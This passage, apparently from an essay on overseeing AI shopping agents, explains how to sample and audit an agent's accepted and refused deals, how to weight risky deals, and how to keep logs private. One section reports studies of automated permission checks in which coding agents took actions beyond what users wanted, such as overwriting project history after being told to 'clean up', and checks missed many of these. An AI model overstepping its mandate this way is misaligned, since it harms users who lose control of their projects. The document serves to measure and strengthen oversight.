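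A rule of thumb gives nearly the same answer. If something has not happened in n cases, and n is more than 30, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n at 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had yet to see a particular complication. For 60 deals, 3/60 is 5%, so about 20 of the 400 could be bad. Those might be 20 pasta swaps that lose $8 in total, or 20 curry sauces that lose $120.

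If the user objects to three of the 60, the best estimate is 5%, but the 95% range is about 1% to 14%, or 4 to 56 deals. A good agent's error rate is harder to estimate than a bad one's because the sample contains so few errors. In the cancer example, if the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers instead of one, the scan's estimated detection rate would have fallen from 87% to 77%.

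Finding even one error also takes more checks when errors are rare. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for checking whether people at AI companies understand work that AI has done, calculates that 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure if a quarter of the work fails. By the same arithmetic, a household would need 90 checks for the same chance of finding an error at an error rate of 5%, and 228 at 2%.

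The refusals need their own sample. If the user reviews 20 of the 60 refused offers and would have wanted five, the agent probably refused about 15 good offers. At $1.50 each, that is $22.50 in missed gains that no complaint would have revealed. (Needless escalations are easier to count, because the user answered every question and the log shows how sure the agent was beforehand.)

Reviewing 80 deals in five monthly digests also takes $19 worth of attention, at 60 cents to open each digest and 20 cents per item. That is too much for a household whose agent might be losing $8 on pasta. A provider could instead add one sampled deal to a digest in each of 1,000 households and combine the answers. If the true error rate were 5%, the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Households with unusual needs, such as the one with the peanut allergy, should still review more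 of their own deals.

Audit results also go out of date. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) studies banks that approve some payments automatically and find out weeks later which were fraudulent. Deng proves that past results alone can't establish the current error rate. Unless something limits how fast conditions change, the same records are consistent with every current approval being right or every one being wrong.

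Deng proposes auditing at random and adding an allowance for the age of the evidence. If an audit puts a household agent's error rate at no more than 5%, the answers are two and a half months old on average, and the rate could rise by 2 percentage points a month, the provider should plan for an error rate of 10%. The allowance is an assumption, and the provider should choose it before seeing the results.

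In Deng's simulations on three sets of financial data, with no allowance for change, the method automated 67% to 84% of decisions. People still reviewed 24% to 46% of cases, including audits. Too few audits delayed automation, and too many eventually created more work than they saved.

### Checking risky deals more often

In a random sample of 60 accepted deals, the user would mostly review low-risk purchases such as pasta. If 40 of the 400 accepted deals were risky, for instance because they involved new sellers, the sample would include only about six of them. The provider can oversample the risky deals, as long as it corrects for this afterwards.

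Say the user reviews 30 of the 40 risky deals and 30 of the 360 routine ones, and objects to six risky deals and one routine deal:

| | Risky deals | Routine deals |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted silently | 40 | 360 |
| Reviewed | 30 | 30 |
| Unwanted among those reviewed | 6 | 1 |
| Deals that each reviewed deal represents | 1.33 | 12 |
| Estimated number unwanted | 8 | 12 |

The sample of 60 deals contained seven unwanted ones, which represent about 20 of all 400 deals, or 5%. The sample's raw rate of 12% is too high because risky deals were oversampled. Each risky deal in the sample stands for only 1.33 deals, while each routine one stands for 12. The estimated 20 unwanted deals therefore consist of eight risky ones and 12 routine ones. If an unwanted risky deal loses $15 and an unwanted routine one 40 cents, the risky deals lost $120 and the routine ones $4.80. Oversampling risky deals puts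 more of the checks where most of the money is lost, but it leaves the estimate for routine deals shaky, since one more objection there would add 12 unwanted deals to the total.

The weights work only if the software records each deal's chance of selection. An auditor who picks a deal because it looks odd may well find a serious error, but can't use the weights to include it in the estimate. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* gives auditors wide discretion over what to examine, but recommends choosing a portion at random or by stratified sampling so that auditors can track trends. A household agent's provider should do the same.

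### Random questions before the deal

A user who reviews a deal afterwards knows how it turned out. If the car charged late and someone unexpectedly had to drive to hospital at midnight, the user may call the delay a mistake, though it was sensible at the time. Hindsight can also hide errors. A user who has already eaten the own-brand pasta may see no point in objecting, even if they would have said no in the shop.

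The agent can avoid this by asking the user about a random sample of deals before making them. It first logs its decision to accept or refuse each offer. Ordinary code then selects, say, one offer in 20 and asks the user whether to accept it. The decision has to come first because seeing which offers were selected could change it. The question shouldn't reveal the agent's choice, since people tend to go along with a recommendation.

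Asking the user about randomly chosen deals also prevents some of the losses it measures, because a user who says no stops the deal. It also covers the kinds of offer the agent never doubts. Asking about one in 20 of 400 accepted deals means 20 questions, or $20 worth of attention if the agent asks them separately. A digest takes less attention per answer, so it makes sense to ask most of the questions when the user already has the app open. Offers that expire overnight then drop out of the sample, so the error rate for late-night charging would have to come from reviewing those deals afterwards.

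Careless approvals weaken this method too. If the user approves half of the unwanted offers without reading them, the audit will find only half of the agent's errors. Reviews after the deal also catch things nobody could have judged in advance, such as the taste of a new sauce. A provider could use random questions for deals that depend on the user's plans or privacy, and reviews after the deal for food.

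### How companies measured automated approval checks

Coding agents are a rare case where companies have published error rates for decisions that software makes for the user. In March 2026, Anthropic tested the AI check that replaces permission prompts in Claude Code's auto mode. The check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from employees' real work. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

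The check works in two stages. A quick filter blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overreaching ones. A slower review of the actions it blocked cut needless blocks to 0.4% but raised missed overreach to 17%. Anthropic accepted this trade-off, as a household does when it raises an escalation threshold.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the action as dangerous but treated a loosely related instruction as consent. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A shopping agent would make the same error if it took "find something cheaper for dinner" as permission to buy any sauce in the shop.

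With only 52 cases, the 95% range for the miss rate is roughly 8% to 30%. A bigger problem than the sample size is that Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, which excludes overreach that nobody noticed. If unnoticed overreach is also harder for software to recognise, the true miss rate is higher.

Anthropic's later comparison of real sessions has a similar limit. In August, Anthropic reported that serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 2.4% of auto mode sessions and 6.3% of manually approved ones. But its safety system had already flagged these sessions, and another AI model graded them, so neither figure is the rate of harm in ordinary use.

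OpenAI used invented cases to test its check on agent actions, because its internal traffic contained too few dangerous ones. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the check approved 99.1% of the real requests it reviewed and stopped 90.3% of the invented overreaching ones. Invented cases can show whether a check catches a known kind of error, but not how often that error happens.

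The choice of cases can greatly change an audit's result. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks that deliberately left unclear how far the agent could go, and found that auto mode missed 81% of the overreaching actions. They don't think this contradicts the 17% miss rate, because that figure came from different tasks. Household instructions such as "handle small deals for me" are probably closer to the unclear tasks.

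Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain much of the problem in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran the same 128 tasks on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, whose checks approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the overreaching actions. Stronger models didn't consistently help. For 132 of the 143 overreaching actions, the rule the agent broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had looked up. When the researchers added a sentence stating the missing limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, the checks missed 8% to 26% of those actions, compared with 67% to 92% in a repeat test without it. The checks also blocked fewer permitted actions when the sentence was included.

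The added sentences came from the test's answer key, so they were more complete than anything a household would write. Still, the result is a good reason to log the exact clause the agent relied on for each deal. If the agent can cite only "handle small deals", an auditor knows the mandate needs another sentence. If it cites "cheaper brands, no peanuts" for a sauce with peanuts, the agent misapplied a clear rule.

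Even with the limits spelled out, Codex's check wrongly approved 16 of 30 actions that it had itself rated as poorly authorised and of medium risk. In 15 of the 16, its reasons included the action being small, limited or reversible. An agent that reasoned this way about groceries could justify almost any 80-cent purchase, so the log should record permission and possible loss separately.

### Who should do the auditing

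Only the user can say whether they wanted the pasta, but few users will calculate sampling weights, and they can't see the offers the agent passed over. The provider has all the records and can compare thousands of households. But it may earn commission on the deals it audits, and it has an interest in reporting a low error rate.

An outside body has less reason to judge the agent too favourably. Governments already audit routine payments this way. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older people, reviews a stratified random sample of claims each year. Its *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)* estimates that 6.55% of traditional Medicare spending in fiscal year 2025, or $28.83 billion, was paid improperly. The reviewers compare each claim with written rules. An outside auditor could likewise check whether a purchase fitted the agent's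 mandate, but would have to ask the household whether anyone wanted it.

The provider's code draws a sample of deals, the user answers questions about them, and an outside auditor occasionally checks the sampling, the wording of the questions and the arithmetic. The auditor should also publish separate error rates for acceptances and refusals, since a provider could lower either rate by raising the other. Auditing every household would be wasteful for 80-cent deals, and a yearly check of each large provider is probably enough.

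### Receipts and the privacy of logs

A user needs much less detail than an auditor. A receipt for the curry sauce could contain five lines:

| Line | Example | What it helps the user find |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Own-brand sauce, contains peanuts | An unsuitable product |
| Price | Saved 80 cents; a peanut-free sauce would have saved 60 | A better alternative |
| Permission | "Cheaper brands of groceries", given on March 12 | An outdated or misread mandate |
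| Commission | The shop pays the agent's provider 5% | A conflict of interest |
| Reversal | Cancel by 6 p.m. tomorrow | A way to undo the deal |

The price line addresses the weakness that Project Deal exposed, since $38 for a folding bike looks fair to someone who doesn't know another agent got $65. The digest should also state how many offers the agent refused and show a few of them.

The log behind the receipts reveals much more than a bank statement. It records what the household turned down, what the agent believed about the people in it, and when they were likely to be out. An entry that explains a refusal with "user may be pregnant" could do more harm than a year of poor grocery substitutions. The law may require some record-keeping, as the pending AI AGENT Act would, but a provider can still choose how much detail to store and where.

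The full log could stay on the user's own device, with the provider holding only a hash of each entry to show that nobody has changed it. An outside auditor would then need only the 80 sampled entries, out of 500, and the number of deals in each group. After the dispute period and the next audit, the device could delete the details and keep only the counts and the user's answers. Nobody could then investigate an error discovered a year later. That is acceptable for groceries, but a household should keep the record of any data it has agreed to share for as long as the other company holds the data.

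Members of the same household may also need privacy from each other. A question about a sampled deal could reveal a birthday present to the person it was bought for. The software should send each question only to the person who gave the mandate, and let that person exclude a deal from review. It should count the exclusions, because an error rate that leaves out the most private deals may be too low.
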